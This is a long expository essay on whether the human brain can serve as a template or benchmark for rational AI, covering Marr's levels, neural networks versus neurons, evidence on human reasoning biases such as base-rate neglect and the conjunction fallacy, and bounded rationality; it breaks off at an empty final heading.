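# The human brain as a model or anchor for machine rationality, and the limits of brain-inspired AI

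## What it means to use the brain as a model or an anchor

The human brain is the most familiar physical system that reasons, and people who build or study reasoning machines have long looked to it. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that either fires or stays silent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how their work accidentally laid a foundation for artificial intelligence. Researchers since then have copied mechanisms from the brain, measured machines against it, treated human judgement as the standard of good reasoning, and proposed to simulate a whole brain in software. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known modern argument that AI researchers should study biological brains.

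The usual reason for using the brain as a model or anchor is that there is no other example to study. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of the two fields, describes the brain as the only example of higher intelligence in nature, and therefore as both a source of inspiration and a benchmark to reach and eventually surpass. But a reason to take inspiration from the brain is often not a reason to use it as a benchmark, or the reverse.

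### Two kinds of rationality

Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence, and instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives roughly these definitions in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* and notes that psychologists who call a judgement irrational are comparing it with probability theory (for beliefs) or decision theory (for choices).

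His example for beliefs concerns a man named Bill. Suppose a woman thinks it 10% likely that Bill plays jazz and 20% likely that he is an accountant who plays jazz. People do make this mistake in experiments. Every jazz-playing accountant is a jazz player, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. In symbols, P(jazz) = P(jazz and accountant) + P(jazz and not accountant), and the last term cannot be negative. Her beliefs are incoherent, meaning that no set of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability can include both. She will also lose money if she bets at her own odds. She will pay 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Bill is a jazz-playing accountant, and sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if he plays jazz at all. She loses at least 10 cents whatever is true of Bill.

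The usual standard for choices is expected utility. An agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. For example, a traveller values catching a flight at 100 and missing it at 0. A taxi gives her a 95% chance of catching it and costs her the equivalent of 20 on the same scale, while a bus gives her a 70% chance and costs her 2. The taxi's expected utility is 0.95 × 100 − 20 = 75 and the bus's is 0.70 × 100 − 2 = 68, so she should take the taxi. If she valued catching the flight at only 50, the totals would be 27.5 for the taxi and 33 for the bus, and she should take the bus.

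The calculation takes her goals as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls a person instrumentally rational "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends", and notes that this could mean either that her attitudes and actions cohere with one another or that she does what she has reason to do. A madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who presses the button he knows will start it, is coherent. So is someone who pours petrol into her tonic because she believes it is gin. Coherence therefore guarantees neither true beliefs nor decent goals, so a machine that is rational in this sense may not be safe.

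Neither standard mentions brains, so the fact that a human brain would form a belief does not make it rational. The brain is still relevant, partly because, as Yudkowsky himself notes, nobody can carry out the full calculations on most real problems. A reasoner that has to work in the world needs a method it can finish in time, some probabilities to start from, and goals. The two standards leave much of this open, but brains already have some version of all three.

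### Model and anchor

A model is a template whose features a designer copies into a machine. An anchor is a fixed reference that people use to define, measure or judge something else, as a platinum bar in Paris once defined the length of the metre. People can use an anchor without copying its features, just as they could measure in metres without making their tape measures out of platinum.

The brain can serve as a model without serving as an anchor, and vice versa. In *Local processors*, a review of what AI might learn from the branches of nerve cells, Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) put the brain's power consumption at about 20 watts. An engineer might use the brain as an anchor by adopting 20 watts as the target for a reasoning machine, even if the machine's circuits look nothing like a brain's. Another engineer might use the brain as a model by copying the way it removes weak connections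 as it grows (engineers call their version pruning). If he then judges the pruned network only by its accuracy and running costs against last year's machine, the brain is not his anchor, because his verdict doesn't depend on whether the network draws more or less than 20 watts.

The two engineers need different evidence. He has to know, or guess, that removing connections does some good in the brain, while she needs only an accurate measurement, not an understanding of the mechanism. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) takes her approach. It proposes testing whether a network's internal activity resembles a brain's as closely as one brain's activity resembles another's. It describes the brain as a "natural reference point" rather than an "optimal blueprint", which allows for machines that surpass it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault,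 Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer, favors using the brain, or at least selected parts of it, as a blueprint.

It is easy to go from measuring machines against the brain to copying it. The brain is a natural standard because it is the only system that everyone agrees is intelligent. But that does not make it a good design to copy, since a single example cannot show which of its features intelligence requires and which are accidents of evolution or of being made of cells.

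### Like the brain in what respect?

A designer who wants a "brain-like" machine has to say how it should resemble the brain. Most people who do this carefully use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr (1982) argued that we have to understand any information-processing device at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the cash register does and why. It adds, rather than multiplying, because people expect a bill to meet certain conditions. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for them in two piles comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr observes that these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes to add them. It might use decimal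 digits, start from the right and carry. The choice of representation matters because decimal notation makes powers of ten easy to spot and powers of two hard to spot, while binary notation does the reverse. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps, which might be cogs or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register by quite different physical means.

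The standards of rationality belong to the computational level. "Choose the option with the highest expected value" specifies a result but leaves the method open. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists several methods that achieve or approximate this result: calculate every expected value and compare them, pick the option with the best payoff in the most likely outcome, or imagine a few possible outcomes and average them. Any of these could run on neurons or silicon, but they don't always lead to the same choice. The traveller who values her flight at 100 will most likely catch it whichever way she goes, so she would take the cheaper bus if she considered only the most likely outcome, but the taxi if she did the full calculation.

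"Brain-like" could mean at least three things. A machine might solve the same problem as the brain, solve it by the same steps, or run on similar parts, and any one of these can be true without the others. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio wrote two algorithms for matching up the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced Marr that the brain uses something close to the later algorithm, not the earlier one. Both were based on the same theory of what needed computing, so the earlier algorithm was brain-like at the computational level but not at the algorithmic level. Feather and colleagues complain that their field still has no clear criteria for calling a model brain-like. They add that spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as neurons do, often predict brain recordings and behaviour worse than ordinary artificial networks.

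Some philosophers of science object to keeping the levels so far apart, because they think a good explanation of the brain has to show how its parts, steps and functions fit together. Marr himself allowed for some influence between levels. Biological wiring grows easily in three dimensions, so a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells, while a computer of his day had roughly as many connections as logic gates. Methods that do many things at once therefore suit the brain's hardware better than they suited the computer's, and a method that works well on one may not work well on the other.

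### Artificial networks and biological ones

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple curve to produce its output. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. This arrangement, called the architecture, is fixed, while the network learns its weights from data. In the simplest kind of training, a program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer to get an error, E. It then uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers, to calculate how a small change in each weight w would alter E. It moves each weight a short step in the direction that reduces E: the new w equals the old w minus η × ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for a very large number of examples. *Understanding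 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such networks have billions of adjustable weights.

The transformer is the architecture behind large language models, which learn from text to predict the next word and can then write and converse. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. Its distinctive step is self-attention, which *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) explains as follows. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the network uses those weights to blend the values into a new representation of the first token. In matrix form, leaving out a scaling factor, this is softmax(QKᵀ)V. In "the dog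 barked because it was hungry", a trained network might give "dog" a large weight when it updates "it". A small ordinary network then transforms each token's representation, and the whole sequence of steps repeats many times.

Biological neurons do much more than artificial units. They communicate in discrete spikes, and their branching inputs, the dendrites, do their own calculations. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that one branch of a human neuron can compute "exclusive or" (yes when exactly one of two inputs is on), for which a standard artificial network needs an extra layer of units. The circuits differ too. König and Negrello stress that the cortex has dense connections running backwards and sideways as well as forwards, that various chemical signals adjust its activity, and that older structures beneath it help steer learning and action. Brains also grow and remove connections throughout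 life, while most artificial networks keep their initial wiring and change only the weights.

Learning may be the largest difference, but the evidence is less settled. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists reasons researchers long thought backpropagation implausible in the cortex: it requires global coordination, long-distance communication, and backward connections whose strengths mirror the forward ones. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) adds that training alternates cleanly between a forward and a backward phase, and brains do not. However, *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* points to cells in several species that respond to a mismatch as if they encoded an error, and argues that some form of backpropagation is the simplest explanation.

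Engineers deliberately left most of the biology out of artificial neural networks so that they could train them. König and Negrello attribute the breakthrough in image recognition to bigger networks, huge labelled datasets and efficient training, rather than to more realistic neurons, and they think biology plays at most a peripheral part in the design of transformers today. They allow that the missing features may still matter for robustness, energy use or learning while in use.

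### An argument in four premises

Most proposals to copy the brain rest on the same argument, which people seldom write out in full:

1. Brains reason well.
2. An identifiable feature of brains makes them do so.
3. Engineers can build that feature into a machine.
4. The machine then inherits the good property.

The same argument can be made about virtues other than reasoning well, such as behaving safely or coping with strange inputs. Mineault and colleagues come close to stating this version in full. They write that humans perform robustly in unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely and cooperate. They attribute these properties to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and they hope to transfer the lessons to AI.

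They also acknowledge the difficulties. People wage war, favour their own families and parties, and reason with systematic biases, so premise 1 is true only of some things that brains do. They propose copying selectively, for example by reproducing the robustness of perception but not the tribalism. Selective copying depends more heavily on premise 2, since one has to know which feature produces which trait, and they concede that it is very difficult to forecast which properties of the brain are critical for safety. Copying everything in biophysical detail would avoid the choice, but they expect that to take many years and to use computation very inefficiently. On premise 4, they note that even a faithful copy could behave in unintended ways once it meets different inputs, as identical twins can lead very different lives. Marr's point about wiring also suggests that a feature may have been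 beneficial only in combination with the rest of the brain.

Different uses of the brain depend on different parts of this argument. Taking human reasoning as the standard for machines depends almost entirely on premise 1. So does defending human shortcuts as a sensible use of limited time and computation, though the premise then becomes that brains reason well given those limits. The proposal to let the brain fix a machine's starting point for induction also needs premise 1, because the machine would initially favor whatever hypotheses a human brain finds simple.

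The search for algorithms that brains and machines share depends on premise 2. So does the comparison of networks with brain recordings, because a likeness is informative about good reasoning only if it picks out a feature that matters. The plan to give machines human-like drives also depends on premise 2, since it assumes that something innate, and not just upbringing or the law, makes people considerate. Copying a whole brain doesn't require premise 2, because nobody needs to know which part matters if all the parts are there, but it makes premise 3 harder to defend.

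Premise 4 is the hardest to satisfy when building a large reasoner out of many small human judgements, because the whole has to preserve the soundness of its parts. It also needs checking in brain-inspired defences against misleading inputs, and in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network whose designers modelled it on the brain's slow and fast processing. In both cases, a good score supports the argument only if the borrowed feature produced it. Using the brain as a yardstick for computation, energy or data is the least demanding use, because it requires only an estimate of what the brain achieves and the resources it uses, with no claim about how it works.

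## How well human reasoning meets the standards of rationality

Psychologists have spent half a century testing premise 1, the claim that brains reason well. They usually give people a problem whose answer follows from logic or probability theory and count how many get it right. They have to choose the problems carefully because probability theory seldom determines how likely a single event is. As Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, it mostly limits which probabilities a person can consistently assign to related events. Two people with different knowledge can disagree about whether it will rain without either reasoning badly. The most informative experiments are therefore those in which people contradict themselves or figures they have just read.

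### A positive test for a rare disease

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked a group of physicians to estimate the chance that a person who tests positive for a disease has it, if they know nothing about her symptoms. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of healthy people test positive.

Suppose the test detects every real case. Bayes' rule then gives the answer:

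P(disease | positive) = P(disease) × P(positive | disease) / P(positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 2%

This is easier to see by counting people. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and all of them test positive, assuming the test misses no cases. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 5%, or 4,995, also test positive. So only 100 of the 5,095 people who test positive have the disease, which is about 2%. The original question didn't include the test's detection rate, but if the test missed some cases, the answer would be even lower.

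Only 18% of the physicians answered 2%, while 45% answered 95%, according to Johnson and Tubau's (2015) review of research on such problems, *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*. Those who answered 95% seem to have subtracted the false-positive rate from 100% and ignored how rare the disease is, a mistake known as base-rate neglect.

Later studies have found the same thing. When Harvard researchers repeated the question in 2014, only 14 of 61 physicians, other hospital staff and medical students got it right, and 95% was again the most common answer, as Science News reported in *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight similar problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of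 them got it wrong. On a score that also accounted for confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. These samples are small, and the 2014 one came from a single hospital, so they are better evidence that the error persists than of how common it is.

An answer of 95% is worse than a bad guess, because it contradicts the figures in the question. Suppose a physician accepts those figures, and accepts that the test detects every case, but still believes 95%. Suppose too that she will trade bets at any price her own probabilities make fair. A bookmaker can then offer her three bets on the next person to take the test:

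- She pays $950 for a ticket worth $1,000 if the person has the disease. If the test is negative, the bet is off and she gets her money back. Her 95% makes this price fair.
- She sells, for $1, a ticket worth $1,000 if the person has the disease and tests positive. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000.
- She pays $48.40 for a ticket worth $950 if the test is positive. The chance of that is 5.095%.

| | Negative test | Positive test, has the disease | Positive test, healthy |
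|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $0 | +$50 | −$950 |
| Second bet | +$1 | −$999 | +$1 |
| Third bet | −$48.40 | +$901.60 | +$901.60 |
| Total | −$47.40 | −$47.40 | −$47.40 |

She loses $47.40 whatever happens. If she had believed the correct probability of 2%, she would have refused to pay more than about $20 for the first ticket, and the bookmaker's scheme would have failed. Few physicians will ever meet such a bookmaker, but the example shows that her loss comes from her beliefs, not bad luck.

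### Linda and the coloured die

Tversky and Kahneman found people breaking an even simpler rule, that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. They described an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When they asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and people also make it when they think Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz.

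Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller better than a bank teller. When one group of students ranked statements by how well Linda fitted them and another group ranked the same statements by probability, the groups' average ranks had a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers removed the description and called Linda just a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

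The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so the researchers changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also tested 103 hospital physicians on problems such as whether a woman with a blood clot in her lung is more likely to have partial paralysis, or partial paralysis and shortness of breath. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition, but paralysis is not. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked the pair of symptoms above the unlikely symptom alone, and 60 of the 62 who were asked about it confirmed that they had read the question in the intended way. A 2022 study, *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, found the same fallacy in an obstetric case and explained that a doctor who overestimates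 the chance that a delivery will go well may wait too long to perform a caesarean.

The same habit leads to bad choices that violate expected utility theory. Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. A student would win $25 if the sequence she chose appeared anywhere in the rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could never appear without the shorter one appearing too. The shorter sequence has about a 12.5% chance of appearing, and the longer one about 8%. Since the prize is the same, the shorter sequence has the higher expected utility for any student who values the money, whatever her attitude to risk. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, which has a higher proportion of greens and so looks more like what the die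 would produce.

### How much depends on the question

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that percentages make people look worse at Bayesian reasoning than they are. They recommended natural frequencies, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines as "frequency counts that preserve base rates". In this form, the medical-test problem says that out of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive, while about 50 healthy people also test positive. A reader can then see that the answer is about 1 in 51 without using Bayes' rule. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments, people solved nearly 50% of problems with natural frequencies but only 16% with probabilities. In *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?* (1996), Cosmides and Tooby used frequencies in a version of the Casscells problem, and 72% of people got it right.

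The jump from 18% to 72% probably overstates the benefit of frequencies. Unlike the original, the new version also stated that the test detects every case, explained what a false positive is, and mentioned that a lottery had decided whom to test, so some of the improvement may have come from a clearer question. Frequencies do help, but often by less. In a preregistered trial from 2025, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, medical and psychology students got only 36% of answers right with natural frequencies, compared with 22% with odds and likelihood ratios, another format meant to make the calculation easier.

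Researchers disagree about why frequencies help. Cosmides and Tooby think evolution gave people a mechanism that works on counts and cannot handle the probability of a single event. Others think frequencies help because they make it obvious which group is part of which. Johnson and Tubau note that both camps agree counts are hardly better than percentages unless they keep people in their natural groups. This fits the second explanation more simply but doesn't rule out the first.

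Familiar content can help as much as familiar numbers. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only they could break the rule. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reports that only 5 of 128 university students solved a version with circles, but 22 of 24 people succeeded when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, although the logic was identical.

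These results make the overall picture less bleak, and *Ending the Rationality Wars* argues that the two sides in this debate disagree much less than their rhetoric suggests. People clearly have some ability to reason about probability and logic. But their answers change with the wording of a problem even when the correct answer stays the same, which is a serious defect in anything meant to serve as a standard.

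### Who gets the answers right

Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied the dispute by comparing how different people reason. Errors should be scattered more or less at random if they were only lapses of attention. If psychologists were using the wrong standard, there would be no reason for more capable or more reflective people to give the textbook answer more often.

Hefter and colleagues gave their participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. (A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10.) Participants who did better on this test also did better on the medical problems. Specialists and senior physicians also did better on those problems than junior physicians, although there were only 30 physicians in all.

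Statistical training has a mixed record in preventing the conjunction fallacy. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rate the two statements about Linda on a scale, 82% of untrained students committed the fallacy, but only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did. However, when the two statements were part of a list of eight, even doctoral students in decision science ranked them in the wrong order 85% of the time. These students certainly knew the rule but didn't notice that it applied.

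One could object that people with training have only learned to repeat the textbook's answers, which doesn't show that those answers are right. Answering this objection requires explaining where the standards come from.

### Can experiments show that people are irrational?

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2012), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments can't demonstrate human irrationality. His argument begins with reflective equilibrium, a method familiar from ethics. We start with intuitions about particular cases, look for simple principles that fit most of them, and adjust both until they agree. We set aside the intuitions that still don't fit, as a physicist tolerates small departures from the ideal gas laws. Cohen thinks this is the only way to justify principles of reasoning, because intuitions about cases are the only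 evidence we have for them.

A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason, their "competence", would also collect intuitions and look for the simplest principles that fit most of them. Because she would use the same evidence in the same way, she would reach the same principles, so human competence must match the correct standards. People still make mistakes, but Cohen regards these as failures of performance, like slips of the tongue by someone who knows her language perfectly well.

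Stich replies that if reasoning is like language, we shouldn't assume that everyone has the same competence in it, because French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences. If people differ, reflective equilibrium will produce several sets of principles, and we need to know which is correct. Cohen could say that each person's principles are right for that person, but then a stupid inference would be good if it came from a sufficiently stupid competence. He could instead side with the majority, but there may not be one, and majorities can be wrong. For instance, most people overlook regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Stich concludes that they reason badly about it rather than that it doesn't matter.

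Stich prefers an account he developed with Richard Nisbett, on which we judge an inference by the principles that experts accept in reflective equilibrium. This fits how people behave, since many give up their intuitions about regression when they learn that statisticians reject them. But we still have to decide who the experts are and what to do when they disagree. As Cosmides and Tooby point out, professional probabilists have long argued over whether probabilities are degrees of confidence or frequencies. On a strict frequency view, "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" may be meaningless.

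The conjunction fallacy is an error whichever side of that dispute is right. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. This is a question about frequencies, and 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is part of the first. The rule they broke also holds in several rival theories of probability. Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages makes the error much rarer. That is a reason to change the question, but the original answer is still wrong.

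The circularity is also less of a problem than it looks. Even if all our evidence for the standards is intuitive, intuitions can conflict, and reflective equilibrium requires us to give some of them up. Tversky and Kahneman call a judgement a fallacy only if most people who make it would agree, once they understood the explanation, that they had made a real mistake and should have known better. This is close to applying reflective equilibrium to the participants. When they showed a group of physicians their conjunction errors, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. The evidence from students is weaker. Untrained students generally accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract, but when 58 of them were given one argument based on the rule and another based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, 65% preferred the second.

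We can also check answers to the medical-test problem without relying on anyone's intuitions about probability, by following up the people who test positive and counting how many are ill. A physician who gives each of them a 95% chance of being ill will be wrong about nearly all of them. Cohen could say that we rely on intuition when we prefer accurate forecasts, but such a general intuition doesn't support the answer of 95%.

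### Evolution as a guarantee

Another defence of human reason appeals to natural selection. Stich reconstructs it from hints in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. True beliefs help animals survive, so evolution should favour ways of thinking that usually produce true beliefs, and such ways of thinking are rational.

Stich rejects both steps. He challenges the first with experiments in which John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided the flavour after a single episode. Stich suspects that most illnesses in wild rats have nothing to do with unusual flavours, in which case this way of learning usually gets the cause wrong. He admits that this is a guess, but evolution could easily produce such a rat, because skipping a safe meal harms a rat much less than eating a poisonous one. He challenges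 the second step with a toad that learns in one trial to avoid a foul-tasting millipede but goes on swallowing metal pellets until it can hardly move. The toad's way of judging food works well for things it normally meets but fails badly on pellets.

The toad is the more worrying example for anyone who wants to copy the brain. Even if human shortcuts worked well for hunter-gatherers, they may fail on unfamiliar problems such as screening tests or reactor safety, and people often want machines for such problems.

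### What human reasoning can prove

The brain remains the best evidence that a physical system can reason generally. People worked out probability theory, devised experiments that exposed their own mistakes, and taught some of their students to avoid those mistakes. Some people reasoning well some of the time is enough to show that general reasoning is possible, even if they need written notes, teachers and colleagues to do it.

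Human judgment can serve as a standard of correct reasoning only if it is right when it conflicts with the calculation. On the medical-test problem, the most common answer people gave was wrong by a factor of almost fifty, so a diagnostic machine tuned to match that answer would reproduce the error.

Even if Cohen's argument succeeds, it doesn't justify using the brain as a standard. If human competence matches the correct principles by definition, an engineer can consult the principles directly and learns nothing more from studying brains. If Stich is right, brains sometimes fall short of the principles, and the engineer should still follow the principles. Some of the brain's errors may be acceptable in exchange for saved time and effort, but defending them that way means judging the brain by a standard that takes time and effort into account.

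## Rationality under limited time and computation

A physician with a full waiting room cannot work out every probability exactly without leaving some patients untreated. Many psychologists therefore think it unfair to compare people with a reasoner that has unlimited time. They ask instead whether the brain does as well as anything could with the same resources, which is a weaker version of premise 1. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, made the idea famous in the 1950s, and later researchers gave it a precise form.

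### From "good enough" to the best program

In his work on what he called bounded rationality, Simon argued that a method of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. It can therefore be rational to take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who can choose one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble she considers pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it. She may miss a better gamble among the other five, but she saves the effort of studying them.

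Satisficing doesn't specify how good an option must be to count as good enough. Someone who would accept $1 and someone who holds out for $9 are both satisficing, and at most one of them has chosen a good threshold.

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a more systematic method called rational analysis. A researcher states the goal of some mental ability, describes the environment it works in, and assumes as little as possible about computational limits. She then derives the best behaviour, compares it with what people do, and revises her assumptions if the two don't match. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater applied this method to Wason's card task, in which people often turn over the even number when they should turn over the odd one. This habit makes sense outside the laboratory. Someone who wonders whether all ravens are black would waste time inspecting things that aren't black,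 since hardly any are ravens.

But the best behaviour may be impossible to compute. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that six variables can cause one another in over 3 million patterns, and that there are over 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups. A brain can't check every possibility each time it learns something, so a theory that ignores computational limits will miss any errors those limits cause.

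AI researchers had the same problem with machines. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. The program could first work out how long to think about each move, but that calculation also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

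Russell and Subramanian's solution is to compare whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments:

l* = argmax over l in L(M) of Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and l is one of those programs. E is an environment the machine might face, and p(E) is the probability of facing it. V(l, M, E) is the value to the designer of everything that happens when M runs l in E, including the effects of any delay. The sum Σ runs over all possible environments, and "argmax" picks l*, the program with the highest total.

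Perfect rationality may be impossible for a given machine, but bounded optimality, which requires only the best program that the machine can run, is always possible. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. That program will sometimes play bad moves, but any program for that computer that avoided them would lose more in other positions.

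Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people by putting a brain in place of the machine. They ask which heuristic, or mental shortcut, a person should use for a particular kind of judgement:

h* = argmax over h in H(B) of ( 𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t, ρ, λ)] )

- B is the brain, H(B) is the set of heuristics it can carry out, and h is one of them.
- u(result) is the value of the judgement or decision that the heuristic produces.
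- t is the time the heuristic takes, and ρ is the amount of mental resources, such as working memory, that it ties up.
- λ is the price of using one unit of those resources for one unit of time. It is an opportunity cost: a student who is deliberating over breakfast is not revising for her exam.
- 𝔼 is an average weighted by probability. Both averages depend on the heuristic, the brain, the environment E, and the person's starting point s₀, which consists of what she can observe and what she already believes.

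The best heuristic, h*, is the one whose benefit most exceeds the value of the time and computation it uses. Lieder (2020) therefore redefines human rationality as using the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources.

Lieder and Griffiths think people don't have to solve this equation themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already given them good heuristics for most decisions. Since people know their environment only from limited experience, a second version of the formula averages over all the environments consistent with a person's information. A heuristic can therefore be resource-rational and still fail in an unfamiliar situation.

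Limited time and computation are only a partial defence of the physicians who answered 95% to the medical-test problem. The calculation takes a minute or two, and a patient's treatment could depend on it, so the effort hardly justifies skipping it. One could still defend the general habit of ignoring base rates, but only by showing that it works well over a lifetime of judgements.

### How many samples to take

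Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. She imagines one way the traffic might be, notes which route would be faster, and perhaps repeats this a few times before going with the majority. Psychologists call each imagined case a sample. Suppose that each sample independently favours the better route with probability 0.7. With three samples, she chooses correctly if all three favour the better route or if exactly two do:

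0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

A right choice is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. The table shows the value of her decision after a deduction for each sample she takes, for three sizes of deduction.

| Samples | Accuracy | Net value at 0.05 a sample | Net value at 0.03 a sample | Net value at 0.01 a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | **0.650** | 0.670 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | **0.694** | 0.754 |
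| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.687 | 0.787 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.451 | 0.631 | 0.811 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.372 | 0.592 | **0.812** |
| 13 | 0.938 | 0.288 | 0.548 | 0.808 |

She should take one sample at the highest price, three at the middle price and eleven at the lowest. She should never buy an even number, because if she breaks ties by tossing a coin, the last sample adds no accuracy. Each extra pair of samples improves her accuracy by less than the pair before. Going from one sample to three adds 0.084, which is more than the pair costs at the middle price (0.06) but less than it costs at the highest (0.10). Going from eleven to thirteen adds only 0.016, which is less than the 0.02 a pair costs at the lowest price.

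Vul and colleagues studied a more realistic version of this problem. In their model, samples come from the person's own uncertainty about the world, so the option that most samples favour may still be wrong. A driver who knew everything she could about the traffic would be right only 70% of the time, and with one sample she would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Extra samples help her less than in the simpler version, and if each one reduces her payoff by 0.01, the best number falls from eleven to five.

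When sampling takes time, many quick, mediocre decisions can be worth more in total than a few careful ones. Imagine someone who has 100 seconds, earns $1 for each right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. If answering takes a second, she can guess 100 times and expect to earn $50 by being right half the time. If she spends another second taking one sample before each answer, she can answer only 50 times and can't earn more than $50 even if she is always right, so she should guess. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, Vul and colleagues find that a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

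People seem to decide in roughly this way. When researchers asked how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer matched a Bayesian calculation based on real baking times. Individual answers were spread out, as if each person had imagined only one cake or a few. The spread could also arise because people know about different cakes, but in other experiments, repeated guesses by the same person had partly independent errors, which fits sampling better.

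Vul and colleagues also checked whether people take more samples when more is at stake. They used 25 earlier studies in which participants repeatedly chose between two options that paid off at different rates. People in such studies tend to "probability match": if one option pays off 70% of the time, they choose it about 70% of the time, although they would earn more by always choosing it. Choosing from one sample produces exactly this pattern, and taking more samples brings people closer to always choosing the better option. Participants seemed to use more samples in studies with higher stakes (a correlation of 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81). This suggests that people think harder when more is at stake, but the evidence is indirect, because Vul and colleagues inferred the number of samples from people's choices, and the studies differed in many other ways.

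### Machines with different limits

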